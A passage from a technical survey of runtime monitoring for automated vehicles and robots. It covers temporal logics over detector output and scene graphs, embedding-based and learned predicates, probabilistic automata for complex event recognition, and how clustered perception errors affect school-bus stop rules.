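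Rules can also be misread because of the order of their operators. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) tested their own logic, which describes traffic on a grid of road cells, by proving which formulas are true in every possible scene. Some results are as expected, such as that one cell forward and one right leads to the same place as one right and one forward. Others show where someone writing a rule could go wrong. "The place where the car is now will eventually be safe" and "the car will eventually be in a safe place" differ only in the order of two operators, and neither implies the other.

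These checks cannot find cases that the rule writer excluded. The junction rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out buses, pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, so replaying recorded traffic could not have exposed the faults behind Waymo's school bus and hand-signal recalls. The recordings also came from overhead drones, which measure positions and speeds far more reliably than a car's own sensors do.

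## Deciding from sensor data whether a rule's conditions hold

Unlike an overhead drone, a car on the road must determine from pixels and laser measurements, many times a second, whether propositions like `bus` and `off` are true. Neural networks supply these values in ordinary driving, though in Austin a person supplied the wrong one. Engineers can define the propositions over a detector's list of objects, a graph of objects and their relations, or distances inside a network's own representation of the image. They can also train a network to output truth values or satisfaction margins directly.

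### Logics for detector output

An object detector turns each camera frame into a list of objects. Each entry has a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box marking the object's place in the image. A tracker adds an identity number, which should stay with the same object from frame to frame. STL fits this data badly because an STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals, while the list grows and shrinks as objects appear and disappear.

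Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues developed in 2018, can refer to the objects in a frame and their attributes. Its quantifiers mean "for every object in this frame" (∀) and "there is an object in this frame" (∃). *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) combined TQTL with a logic of regions to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also compare the positions and overlaps of bounding boxes.

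Take the requirement that a detected pedestrian does not vanish in the next frame. Toyota's *STPL*, a short summary of the work, calls this kind of requirement object persistence. In simplified notation it reads

`G ∀a (pedestrian(a) → X ∃b (b = a))`

At every frame, and for every object a in it that the detector classes as a pedestrian, the next frame must contain an object b with the same identity. Here is an invented recording:

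| Frame | Detector's list |
|---|---|
| 1 | no. 7 pedestrian (0.91), no. 8 car (0.97) |
| 2 | no. 7 pedestrian (0.88), no. 8 car (0.97) |
| 3 | no. 8 car (0.96) |
| 4 | no. 9 pedestrian (0.90), no. 8 car (0.97) |

The formula fails at frame 2 because frame 3 has no object 7. This check needs no labeled images, but it does not show which frame is wrong. The detector may have missed a real person in frame 3 or reported one that did not exist in frames 1 and 2. The tracker can also cause a false alarm: if it had given the same person the number 9 in frame 3, the formula would have failed even though the detector had found the person in every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker assigns identities correctly.

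The formula also needs two repairs. On a finite recording, `X` ("next") is false at the last frame, so every pedestrian still in view when the recording stops counts as a violation. Replacing `X` with `¬X¬` fixes this, because `¬X¬` is true at the last frame and means the same as `X` everywhere else. The rule must also allow for pedestrians who walk out of the picture, so it should apply only to boxes that are, say, at least 50 pixels from the left and right borders. This condition is geometric, so it requires STPL. A person who steps behind a parked van still causes a false alarm unless the rule has an exception for that too.

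Other checks also work without ground truth, a record of what was really there. A car's box in one frame should overlap its box in the next, since the car moves only a short distance between frames, and every three-dimensional box should contain at least one laser point. A rule that an object must not change class flagged a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, in which a cyclist's class changed to pedestrian in the third frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used such rules to find inconsistencies in the labels supplied with public datasets. They cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of how dangerous errors of this kind can be. An Uber test car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class and so could not predict the person's path.

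Checking such rules can be slow because a program may have to examine every pair of objects when a formula has two quantifiers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a part of STPL that a program can check in polynomial time. Their tool works offline on recordings.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, a system that generates monitors from STL formulas to check a detector during the drive. Yang and Wang tested it on the pedestrian detector YOLOv4 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The rule was that any object classed as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor counts, in a sliding window, the frames that meet the confidence requirement. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

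In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of these 29, the simulated car turned into low sun and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. A rule about "any object classed as a pedestrian" is trivially true when the list of detected objects is empty, so the monitor caught this failure only because it also tracked objects over time and detected that one had vanished.

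The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the requirement, and the monitor checks the same requirement on the same output. The two misses are more informative, because in both the detector confidently and consistently classed a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no actual pedestrian may be labelled a statue, but it can be checked only in a simulator, where each object's true identity is known. A car on the road could check that objects labelled as statues do not move, but this would still miss a person standing still at the kerb.

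Consistency checks in general cannot reveal objects that a detector misses entirely, because a detector that never registers a pedestrian satisfies every rule about the pedestrians it has registered. To test for such omissions, someone has to mark the objects that matter. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, criticises TQTL on this ground and because it judges perception separately from what the car does with the result. The chapter instead uses confusion matrices, which show how often a detector mistakes one class for another, to calculate how likely the whole system is to break its rule.

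### Scene graphs

Most traffic rules are about relations, such as who is behind whom and who reached the junction first. A scene graph records these relations as labelled edges, such as "is in" or "too close", between nodes that represent vehicles, people, lanes and junctions. A proposition is then a query on the graph. For example, "the car is too close to someone" is true if at least one "too close" edge leaves the car's node.

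An earlier monitor of this type, the Scene Graph Safety Monitor, answered each query with true or false and passed only that answer to an LTL formula. This loses the identity of the objects. Suppose a rule forbids being too close to the same vehicle for two steps in a row. A car that is too close to a van at one step, changes lanes, and is too close to a different car at the next step obeys this rule. But the proposition "too close to someone" is true at both steps, so the monitor reports a violation.

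Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Scene Flow Specifications*, solved this with a language called SceneFlow, in which a variable stands for one particular object throughout the formula. The rule becomes `¬(close(e) ∧ X close(e))`, for every vehicle e and every starting step. To check it, the monitor starts a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle at each step:

| Step | Vehicle that e stands for | Too close? | Result |
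|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | van | yes | keep checking |
| 1 | other car | no | no violation, copy ends |
| 2 | van (copy from step 1) | no | no violation, copy ends |
| 2 | other car (new copy) | yes | keep checking |

To find out how often this matters, the researchers went through all 207 sections of Virginia's traffic code that regulate driving and judged 114 relevant to self-driving cars. The earlier monitor could express 87 of these in full, and SceneFlow can express 110. The remaining four, including the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to express in any logic. Coverage improved most for right of way, because five of the 12 right-of-way sections depend on tracking who arrived when.

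*Scene Flow Specifications* gives formulas for eight rules. They cover following too closely, yielding to a vehicle on the right, yielding to one that arrived earlier, yielding to emergency vehicles, passing bicycles, overtaking in the opposing lane, keeping the right lane through a junction and keeping back from emergency vehicles. With shortened names, the rule on earlier arrivals is

`(at(e1,j) ∧ ¬at(e2,j) ∧ stop_sign(e2) ∧ X (at(e1,j) ∧ at(e2,j))) → X X ((at(e2,j) ∧ ¬inside(e2,j)) U ¬at(e1,j))`

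If e1 is at junction j and e2 arrives one step later, facing a stop sign, then e2 must wait at the edge of the junction until e1 has gone. The plain "until" causes no problem here, although it did in the bus rule, because the monitor reports a violation only when no continuation could satisfy the formula. If e1 is still at the junction when the recording ends, that does not count as a violation by e2.

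The researchers ran three research driving systems, TCP, LAV and InterFuser, through 30 tests in CARLA and counted these violations:

| Rule | TCP | LAV | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to a vehicle that arrived earlier | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Leave the junction in the matching lane | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Stay 7 metres from a bicycle when passing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bicycle rule in the table is deliberately stricter than Virginia law, which requires three feet. The researchers approximated the legal distance as two metres between centres, and no system violated it. The 34 failures to yield are more serious, although CARLA's ranking had never scored the systems on such rules. Other simulated road users failed to yield 69 times.

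Some of these counts may depend on how the researchers defined "at the junction". In a separate recorded scenario, the monitor flagged three vehicles for going out of turn because they had stopped several metres behind the line. Under the definition, they had not yet arrived and so had no place in the order. In another scenario, the monitor flagged an ambulance that drove through a stop sign for failing to yield, because the formula for earlier arrivals has no exception for emergency vehicles.

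All the graphs came from the simulator's internal data, so the tests show that the rules work when the facts are correct, but not that a network could extract those facts from camera images. A network would also have to keep track of each object's identity over time, even while the object is hidden. In SceneFlow an object stays in the graph after it disappears from view, but the engineer has to decide which of its attributes to keep. The lane layout can safely persist, but the colour of a traffic light should not. An officer's stop signal is harder to handle. If it expires too early, the car repeats the mistake behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, and if it never expires, the car may keep waiting after the officer has left.

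Checking the rules quickly enough is also difficult. A direct implementation would have needed about 10^28000 automaton copies for one rule with three variables on the study's recordings. Considering only objects of the right type and assigning objects to variables as late as possible reduced this to about 10^8. When the monitor checked only the test car's own violations, with all rules running in parallel, it processed 99.6% of frames within the half-second limit, but the slowest frame took 13.5 seconds. Processing time grows with the number of objects, so delays are most likely at busy junctions, where the rules on yielding matter most.

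Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) argue in *Abstract Scene Graphs* that written graph queries require specialist knowledge and are error-prone. In their method, an engineer draws the required situation as a small graph, and a program searches for it in the current scene. Lawyers and safety officers could discuss such a drawing. However, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and they say this limits its use on the road. Other researchers have used SceneFlow for testing before deployment. *STADA* (2026) splits each formula into the situation in which it applies and the behaviour it then requires, and uses this split to generate test scenarios.

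### Distances between embeddings

Some conditions, such as whether a gripper is holding an object, are easy to show in a picture but hard to define with boxes and edges. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) therefore defines propositions by example. The method uses an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together.

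In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), an engineer defines a proposition by supplying one or more reference images that show the condition. The monitor computes the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding, and the proposition is true if that distance is at most a threshold ε. ETL combines these propositions with "not", "and" and "until", as LTL does.

In Kapoor and colleagues' example, the references show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the formula requires the object to remain ungrasped throughout. The threshold is 0.409.

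| Step | Distance to nearest reference | Margin (0.409 − distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The smallest margin is −0.018, so the formula is violated at step 15, the frame in which the gripper holds the object. Unlike a margin in metres, this number has no physical meaning. It shows that the verdict was close, but not what would have to change in the scene to reverse it.

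What the monitor detects depends on the threshold ε, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways of setting it. Both need recorded runs with every frame correctly labelled. The first picks the threshold with the best F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both precision and recall are. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the monitor detects. The second applies conformal prediction to the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the condition holds. In a new run, the monitor then has at least the chosen probability of detecting the condition in all the frames where it holds.

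This guarantee covers missed cases but not false detections, so the wording of the proposition affects safety. If the proposition is "the bus signals are on", a lenient threshold makes the car wait too often. If it is "the bus signals are off", the same procedure makes the monitor more likely to accept "off" even when the lamps are flashing. For the guarantee to favour caution, an engineer has to write the proposition to describe the dangerous condition and calibrate on that.

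The experiment closest to driving used a simulated vehicle moving between the corners of a square. F1 scores were 0.80 to 0.85, and the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The monitor was correct in more than 96% of cases, but high accuracy is easy to achieve when a condition is usually false.

In the remaining experiments, on robot manipulation, the monitor averaged an F1 of 0.817 across three simulated tasks, against 0.790 for the better of two existing embedding-based monitors. Its F1 ranged from 0.961 for picking and placing to 0.593 for sorting blocks. On real recordings from the DROID dataset, the monitor scored 0.813 and recovered the order of the steps in four episodes out of five. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL scored 0.390 on the same recordings, but it was a small model (two billion parameters) released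 in 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Kapoor and colleagues note that people cannot fully interpret the propositions and that the method fails when the encoder places different conditions close together. The failed DROID episode was an example of the second problem. This problem could be serious for the bus rule, since lighting a bus's lamps changes only a few pixels. An embedding of the whole image also has no identity numbers, so it cannot easily represent "the same vehicle as before".

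### Learning predicates from verdicts on whole rules

A network can also learn named predicates such as `holding` and `close`, but labelling every predicate for every pair of objects in every image takes a lot of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that reduces this work. Experts write the safety rules, and annotators need only mark whether an image satisfies or breaks each rule that applies to it.

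An existing detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects, and a small network assigns each predicate a value between 0 and 1. A reasoner then evaluates the rule using only differentiable operations, so training can trace an error back to the reasoner's inputs. It computes "and" as the product of the values, "not" as 1 minus the value, and "or" as a smooth version of the maximum.

Suppose a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person, and the network outputs 0.9 for `holding` and 0.3 for `close`. The reasoner computes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the annotator marked the scene as unsafe, the loss is −log 0.27, and training raises both values. The gradient's magnitude is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for `close` and 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for `holding`, so training mainly corrects the less certain predicate.

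Training can also correct the wrong predicate. If the scissors lie on a table beside the person and the gripper is empty, the scene is safe under this rule, and the network's mistake is the 0.9 for `holding`. The loss is now −log(1 − 0.27), and training lowers `close` three times as strongly as `holding`, although the scissors are close. Other images, and other rules that use the same predicates, have to correct this, so the method needs a varied set of rules to learn predicates that mean what their names suggest.

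The researchers tested NEUPRO on REASON, a set of real robot images they collected covering seven tasks. NEUPRO judged 92% of scenes correctly across all tasks, compared with 55% for Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with nine billion parameters. Classifiers trained separately for each task scored 79% to 98%, but they could not provide explanations for their outputs, and no single one could handle all the tasks. NEUPRO's predicates also remained highly accurate on new objects and in new tasks, although the test of individual predicates used only five images per predicate.

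In one test, a cup above a laptop counted as unsafe and a towel in the same place counted as safe. NEUPRO classified every case correctly by combining the spatial relation with background facts about which objects are hard. Without the task's rules in its prompt, Qwen3.5 classified nearly everything as safe, getting 96% of the towel cases right and none of the cup cases.

NEUPRO works on single images and has no temporal predicates. An engineer could feed its outputs to an automaton frame by frame, after choosing a threshold that turns an output such as 0.9 into "true", but errors would accumulate over frames. NEUPRO also has no information about objects that Grounding DINO fails to detect, and it cannot flag a danger that no rule describes.

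### One calibrated network for many formulas

A monitor with a conformal guarantee usually needs a new calibration, and often a new network, when its rule changes. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (May 2026), Hoxha, Schön and colleagues train and calibrate one network for a whole family of formulas. The network predicts satisfaction margins from a short sequence of images. The formulas describe what has already happened, for example "the way ahead has been clear throughout the last 16 steps", so checking them requires no forecast.

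Every formula in the family is built from a fixed dictionary of basic formulas. Each basic formula applies "always" or "at least once" to one quantity, such as clearance or speed margin, over one time window. The experiments use seven quantities and five time windows, which gives 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 basic formulas. The network predicts the margins of all 70, which Hoxha and colleagues call the semantic basis. Taking minima and maxima of these margins then gives the margin of any combination with "and" and "or". By comparison, storing the seven quantities for the current step and the previous 16 would take 119 numbers. Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information than the semantic basis is enough to calculate the margin of every formula in the family, provided that the calculated margin never decreases when an input rises and the calculation never enlarges an error.

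That condition also makes one calibration enough. Suppose that, with 90% probability, no prediction is more than 0.5 too high. If the predicted margins for "clear ahead" and "clear to the left" are 1.4 and 0.9, then with that probability the true margins are at least 0.9 and 0.4, and the margin for "clear ahead and to the left" is at least 0.4, the smaller of the two. The same subtraction works for every formula in the family, including formulas written after calibration. The monitor certifies a moment as safe if the margin is still positive after the subtraction.

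An alternative, the rolling monitor, predicts only the seven current values and stores its earlier predictions. This is easier to learn, but one bad prediction can make the result for a long window inaccurate. The table compares how much each monitor has to subtract at the 90% level for the rule "clear in front throughout the last K steps". When a user asks about one formula, the monitor can recompute this amount from stored calibration errors, without new data.

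| Test | K | Semantic basis | Rolling monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot among pedestrians | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Simulated robot among pedestrians | 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Waymo Open Motion recordings | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Waymo Open Motion recordings | 16 | 1.91 | 2.94 |

For a lane-change rule that requires clearance in front and on both sides, the semantic basis certified 77% of moments in the Waymo recordings and the rolling monitor certified 68%. Neither certified an unsafe moment.

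However, these figures are for a guarantee that holds at one randomly chosen moment of a drive. A rule such as "stay stopped" has to hold at every moment, so it needs a guarantee that covers all moments of the drive at once. In the simulation, this stronger guarantee raises the subtraction for K = 1 from 0.33 to 5.78 and lowers the share of moments that the semantic basis can certify from 99% to 54%, although the way ahead was always clear.

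The inputs were also easier than camera images. Hoxha and colleagues drew overhead pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. For the Waymo tests, they drew them from recorded positions, so another system had already found the vehicles. Training and calibration require the true physical state. The bus rule would also not fit in 16 steps, which is 1.6 seconds at ten steps per second. A school bus stops for much longer than that, so an automaton would still have to record that the car has stopped.

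### Interpretability, labels and new rules

| Method | What a person can inspect | Labels | What a new rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQTL, STPL | Classes, confidences, boxes and identities | None for consistency checks, beyond those used to train the detector | A formula, if the detector has the classes |
| Scene graphs | Named objects and relations | Objects and relations, to train a network that builds the graph | A formula, if the graph has the relations |
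| ETL | Reference images and a distance | Reference images, and labels for every frame of the calibration runs | New references and a new threshold |
| NEUPRO | A value for each named predicate | One verdict per applicable rule and image | A formula, if the predicates exist; otherwise more training |
| Semantic basis | Margins of named quantities | The true physical state | Nothing within the family; retraining for a new quantity |

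Accuracy cannot be compared across the experiments because each used different data and a different definition of success. None of them used real road images to determine whether a traffic rule was followed.

The differences in the last column matter, for example, if a city orders driverless cars to obey school crossing guards and the existing perception system has no such category. Engineers could write the formula in an afternoon, but a detector or a scene graph could not supply the facts it needs until they had collected and labelled images of guards and retrained a network. The semantic basis would need new training episodes with the guard's true state, and then recalibration. NEUPRO could learn the new predicate from scenes marked only as compliant or not, if Grounding DINO can find the guard. ETL could start soonest, with a few reference pictures and some labelled drives, if its encoder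 can tell a raised stop sign from a lowered one.

If the car then drives past a guard, investigators will want to know which fact was wrong. A scene graph can show that the car detected the guard but recorded the sign as lowered. ETL can show only that the image's distance from the nearest reference was 0.43, above the limit of 0.41.

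## Detecting events that unfold over many frames

A perception system that reads a crossing guard's sign correctly in 99 out of 100 frames still has to determine when the guard started and finished stopping traffic. Suppose it reads a school bus's signals as on, on, off, on. The bus could have made one long stop, with one frame misread, or two short stops. A car that set off at the third frame broke the rule if there was one stop, but not if there were two.

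### Complex event recognition

Researchers call the step from momentary detections to events *complex event recognition*. *Complex Event Recognition with Symbolic Register Transducers* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2024) describes the input as a time-ordered stream of simple events, together with patterns that relate them. The output is a stream of complex events, one for each time the input completes a pattern. The next section covers the harder problem of predicting an event before it completes.

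Ntouni, Banelas and Giatrakos (2025), in *NeuroFlinkCEP*, give an example from a factory where robots carry material between production stations. Neural networks supply two simple events: S means that the robot detects a station, and D that it is making the turns and speed changes of a delivery manoeuvre. A successful delivery is the pattern

`(¬S)* · ¬S · (S ∧ ¬D)* · (S ∧ D)`

The dot means "followed by", and the star means "any number of times, including none". The robot must first have no station in view, then detect one, and then manoeuvre towards it. Here is an invented recording:

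| Frame | What happens | Network's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No station in view | ¬S, ¬D | Pattern begins |
| 2 | Station comes into view | S, ¬D | Pattern continues |
| 3 | Robot manoeuvres | S, D | Delivery reported |
| 4 | Robot still manoeuvres | S, D | Nothing new |
| 5 | Robot still manoeuvres | ¬S, D (station missed) | Pattern begins again |
| 6 | Robot still manoeuvres | S, D | Second delivery reported |

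One missed detection has turned one delivery into two.

Users of NeuroFlinkCEP also choose how closely events must follow one another. Strict contiguity requires matching events to be adjacent, while relaxed contiguity lets the system skip events that do not fit. It can then find "bus stops, signals go on, child crosses" even if a cyclist passes in between. Free skipping would be a mistake for the bus rule, which forbids a movement between the stop and the end of the signals, because the system could skip that movement. A time window limits how long a pattern may take to complete. Ntouni and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration, without accuracy figures.

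Some patterns compare events with each other, such as "the vehicle is faster than at the previous reading". An ordinary automaton cannot store a speed, so Alevizos and colleagues add registers that hold earlier events. They prove that these automata cannot, in general, express the negation of a pattern, but can if the pattern has a limited time window.

### Running an automaton on probabilities

The delivery pattern needs true-or-false symbols, so each network output must first pass through a threshold that treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) instead keeps the probabilities and uses them to update a probability distribution over the automaton's states with every frame.

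The update requires the probability of each transition. In the bus rule, several transitions depend on whether the signals are active, which means that the red lamps are flashing or the stop arm is out: `lamps ∨ arm`. *Weighted model counting* computes the probability of such a formula from the probabilities of its propositions. It takes every combination of truth values that makes the formula true, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds the products. With invented network outputs of 0.8 for `lamps` and 0.5 for `arm`, the calculation is

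| `lamps` | `arm` | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| | Total | 0.90 |

The number of combinations can double with each new proposition, so NeSyA compiles each formula once into a circuit of additions and multiplications that is quick to evaluate for each frame. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the propositions are independent given the image. On a real bus, the lamps and the arm tend to activate together, so the correct figure could be as low as 0.80.

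The belief then follows a forward recursion:

`αₜ(q) = Σ αₜ₋₁(q′) · Pₜ(q′ → q)`

Here αₜ(q) is the probability that the automaton is in state q after frame t, Pₜ(q′ → q) is the weighted model count of the condition for moving from q′ to q, and the sum runs over all states q′.

Suppose the automaton for the bus rule is certainly in *Holding*, and wheel sensors measure the car's motion exactly. The probabilities of active signals in the next three frames are 0.9, 0.6 (because of glare) and 0.9, which are again invented numbers. The car sets off in the third frame.

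| Frame | Signals active | Car | Clear | Approaching | Holding | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | standing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | standing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | standing | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | moving | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.54 |

In frame 2, for example, *Holding* receives 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54 from itself and 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 from *Clear*, for a total of 0.60. In frame 3, *Violation* receives 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, and *Approaching* receives 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36.

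The 54% is much too low. The 0.36 in *Approaching* comes from traces in which the signals went off for a single frame and came back on just as the car set off, which real bus signals do not do. The recursion allows such traces because NeSyA multiplies the probabilities of successive frames as if the frames were independent. If the signals cannot change within three frames, they were either on throughout, with weight 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486, or off throughout, with weight 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the car broke the rule is 0.486 / 0.490, or 99%. An engineer could correct the recursion by adding a model of how often signals switch. The 99% still depends on the assumption that glare in one frame does not make glare in the next more likely.

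*RT-NeuS* (2026), a system that answers questions about long videos, instead treats windows of consecutive frames as the states of a Markov chain. A model checker, a program that tests a formula against a model, then computes the probability that a temporal formula holds and finds a stretch of video that satisfies it.

### NeSyA's results

Earlier systems of this kind were slow. *Robust Complex Event Processing with Sparse Data Using a Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepProbCEP, which joins a neural network to probabilistic logic rules. DeepProbCEP needed fewer labelled examples than a plain neural network, but the paper lists training and inference time among its drawbacks. DeepProbCEP builds on the DeepProbLog language. In a test by Manginas and colleagues, one training update on a sequence of 15 images took 140 seconds with DeepProbLog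 and 0.02 seconds with NeSyA.

They also tested NeSyA on CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos. The task was to label every frame by whether a pair of people were meeting, moving or doing neither. A network used a cropped image of each person to estimate the probabilities that the person was walking, running, active or inactive. A three-state automaton combined these with a yes-or-no value for whether the two people were close. The competing systems passed the same kind of input to an LSTM or a Transformer, two general-purpose networks for sequences, which had to learn the structure of the events from examples. They used eight sequences for training and three for testing, with an average length of 411 frames.

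| System | Parameters | F1 on test sequences, averaged over the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 0.26 million | 0.85 ± 0.20 |
| Transformer | 2.66 million | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.40 million | 0.56 ± 0.21 |

The lead over the Transformer is small compared with the spread between runs, and Manginas and colleagues advise caution. The table also gives each system's best result from three training settings, judged on the test sequences. CAVIAR's human annotators and the automaton disagreed about when some events began and ended, and the researchers took the automaton's version as the truth. This gave NeSyA another advantage because it worked with a perfect rule, which nobody has for real traffic.

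A newer comparison shows what the automaton costs. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, evaluate a temporal formula directly on the network's outputs, replacing "and" with multiplication and working backwards from the last frame. They trained both methods on sequences of images of handwritten digits. At the greatest length, 200 steps, the results were

| Formula | Method | Sequences judged correctly | Time for the logic, per pass through the training data |
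|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Direct | 97.6% | 0.008 s |
| Simpler | NeSyA | 97.6% | 5.9 s |
| More complex | Direct | 94.7% | 1.6 s |
| More complex | NeSyA | 92.9% | 32.6 s |

This matters for training, where automata can serve as network layers (as a later section explains), but less in a moving car. NeSyA's recursion needs only the previous belief and the new frame, whereas a calculation that begins at the last frame must restart with each new frame. The direct method's output is also not a probability. For example, if p has the value 0.9, the method gives "p and p" a value of 0.81 instead of 0.9.

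### Exact rules and learned detectors

Engineers could also train a network to detect the whole event from examples, without a rule. *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches* (Han and Srivastava, 2024) compared the two options on sound and wrist-motion data. The training set contained 10,000 simulated five-minute sequences, made by joining real five-second clips of actions such as eating and washing. The detectors had to report three kinds of hygiene lapse, such as eating without having washed in the previous two minutes. A classifier that named 91% of actions correctly, followed by a hand-written state machine, reached an average F1 of 0.87. The best purely neural detector, a Transformer, reached 0.46. The neural detectors often detected an event but reported it many times in a row instead of once, when it was complete.

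The state machine found only 28% of the lapses that followed restroom use, probably because one misclassified action is enough to make it miss that pattern.

*Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reversed the ranking. It used ten events, a classifier with 95% accuracy and a different training procedure for the networks. Mamba, a network that carries a compact running memory from step to step, came first with an F1 of 0.92 on five-minute sequences, ahead of the state machine. The LSTM came second, although it had scored zero on all three lapses in 2024, which suggests the earlier gap was partly due to poorly trained networks. Language models had trouble with timing even when given the correct list of actions, without sensor noise. The best of them, o3-mini, scored 0.89 for recognising which of three events had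 occurred but 0.50 when the timing counted. Current models are much stronger than o3-mini, so these scores are out of date.

In *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a learned reasoner and the exact state machines the same action labels, 5% of which were wrong.

| Length of sequence | F1, exact state machines | F1, learned reasoner |
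|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 15 minutes | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 30 minutes | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The state machines define the events in this benchmark, so all of their errors come from wrong labels. The learned reasoner only approximates the rules but tolerates some wrong labels, perhaps because it has also learned which sequences are common in the simulated routines and discounts unlikely ones. Discounting unlikely sequences might not help on the road, where the events that matter most are rare. When the researchers tested their complete system on traces from a different simulator, its F1 on five-minute sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and retraining recovered most of the drop.

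The learned reasoner was also sensitive to label errors. With perfect labels, it scored 1.00 on five-minute sequences. Replacing 1% of the labels at random cut the score to 0.87, and replacing 5% cut it to 0.57.

### A 1% frame error in a 20-second stop

At 10 frames a second, a 20-second stop behind a school bus lasts 200 frames. If the network misses the active signals in 1% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that all 200 readings are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The network would therefore miss the signals at least once in 87% of such stops, and a car that acted on each frame alone would then be free to drive off.

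The usual remedy is to wait for several "off" readings in a row. The probability that three given frames are all misses is 0.01³, or one in a million. A run of three can begin at 198 places, so requiring three readings lowers the chance of a false release to about 0.02% per stop, but the car reacts 0.2 seconds later when the signals do go off. A fleet that made 10,000 such stops a day would still have about two false releases a day.

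Real errors are not independent across frames, because their causes last longer than one frame. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, contrasts rain, which can disturb each frame separately, with the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which keeps causing the same error. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) measures how long missed detections last as well as how often they occur. In its simulations of one car following another, the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

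In the next table, the miss rate is 1% of frames in every row, and only how the misses cluster differs. The middle row uses a two-state Markov chain in which a run of misses lasts ten frames on average.

| How misses occur | At least one miss in the stop | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87% | 0.02% |
| In spells averaging one second | 19% | 16% |
| Throughout a stop or not at all | 1% | 1% |

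When misses cluster, fewer stops contain one, but waiting loses most of its benefit. In the middle row, a false release is about 800 times as likely as it would be if misses were independent. To bring it below 1%, the car would have to wait for 29 "off" readings in a row, which takes almost three seconds, an acceptable delay behind a school bus. In the last row, waiting does not help at all, and the car needs evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a second camera at another angle.

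Waiting for more frames is not always safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stationary one. The moving car's tracker loses the stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would practically never happen if misses were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, but if they come in spells averaging ten frames, about a quarter of the spells last at least 14 frames.

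### Detection delay and deadlines

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadworks detector that balances false alarms against delay. The detector computes a confidence for each frame and smooths it by adding 0.3 times the new value to 0.7 times the previous average. It treats the car as entering a work zone when the average exceeds 0.70 and as leaving when the average drops below 0.45. The gap between the thresholds prevents the state from switching back and forth when the average hovers near either threshold.

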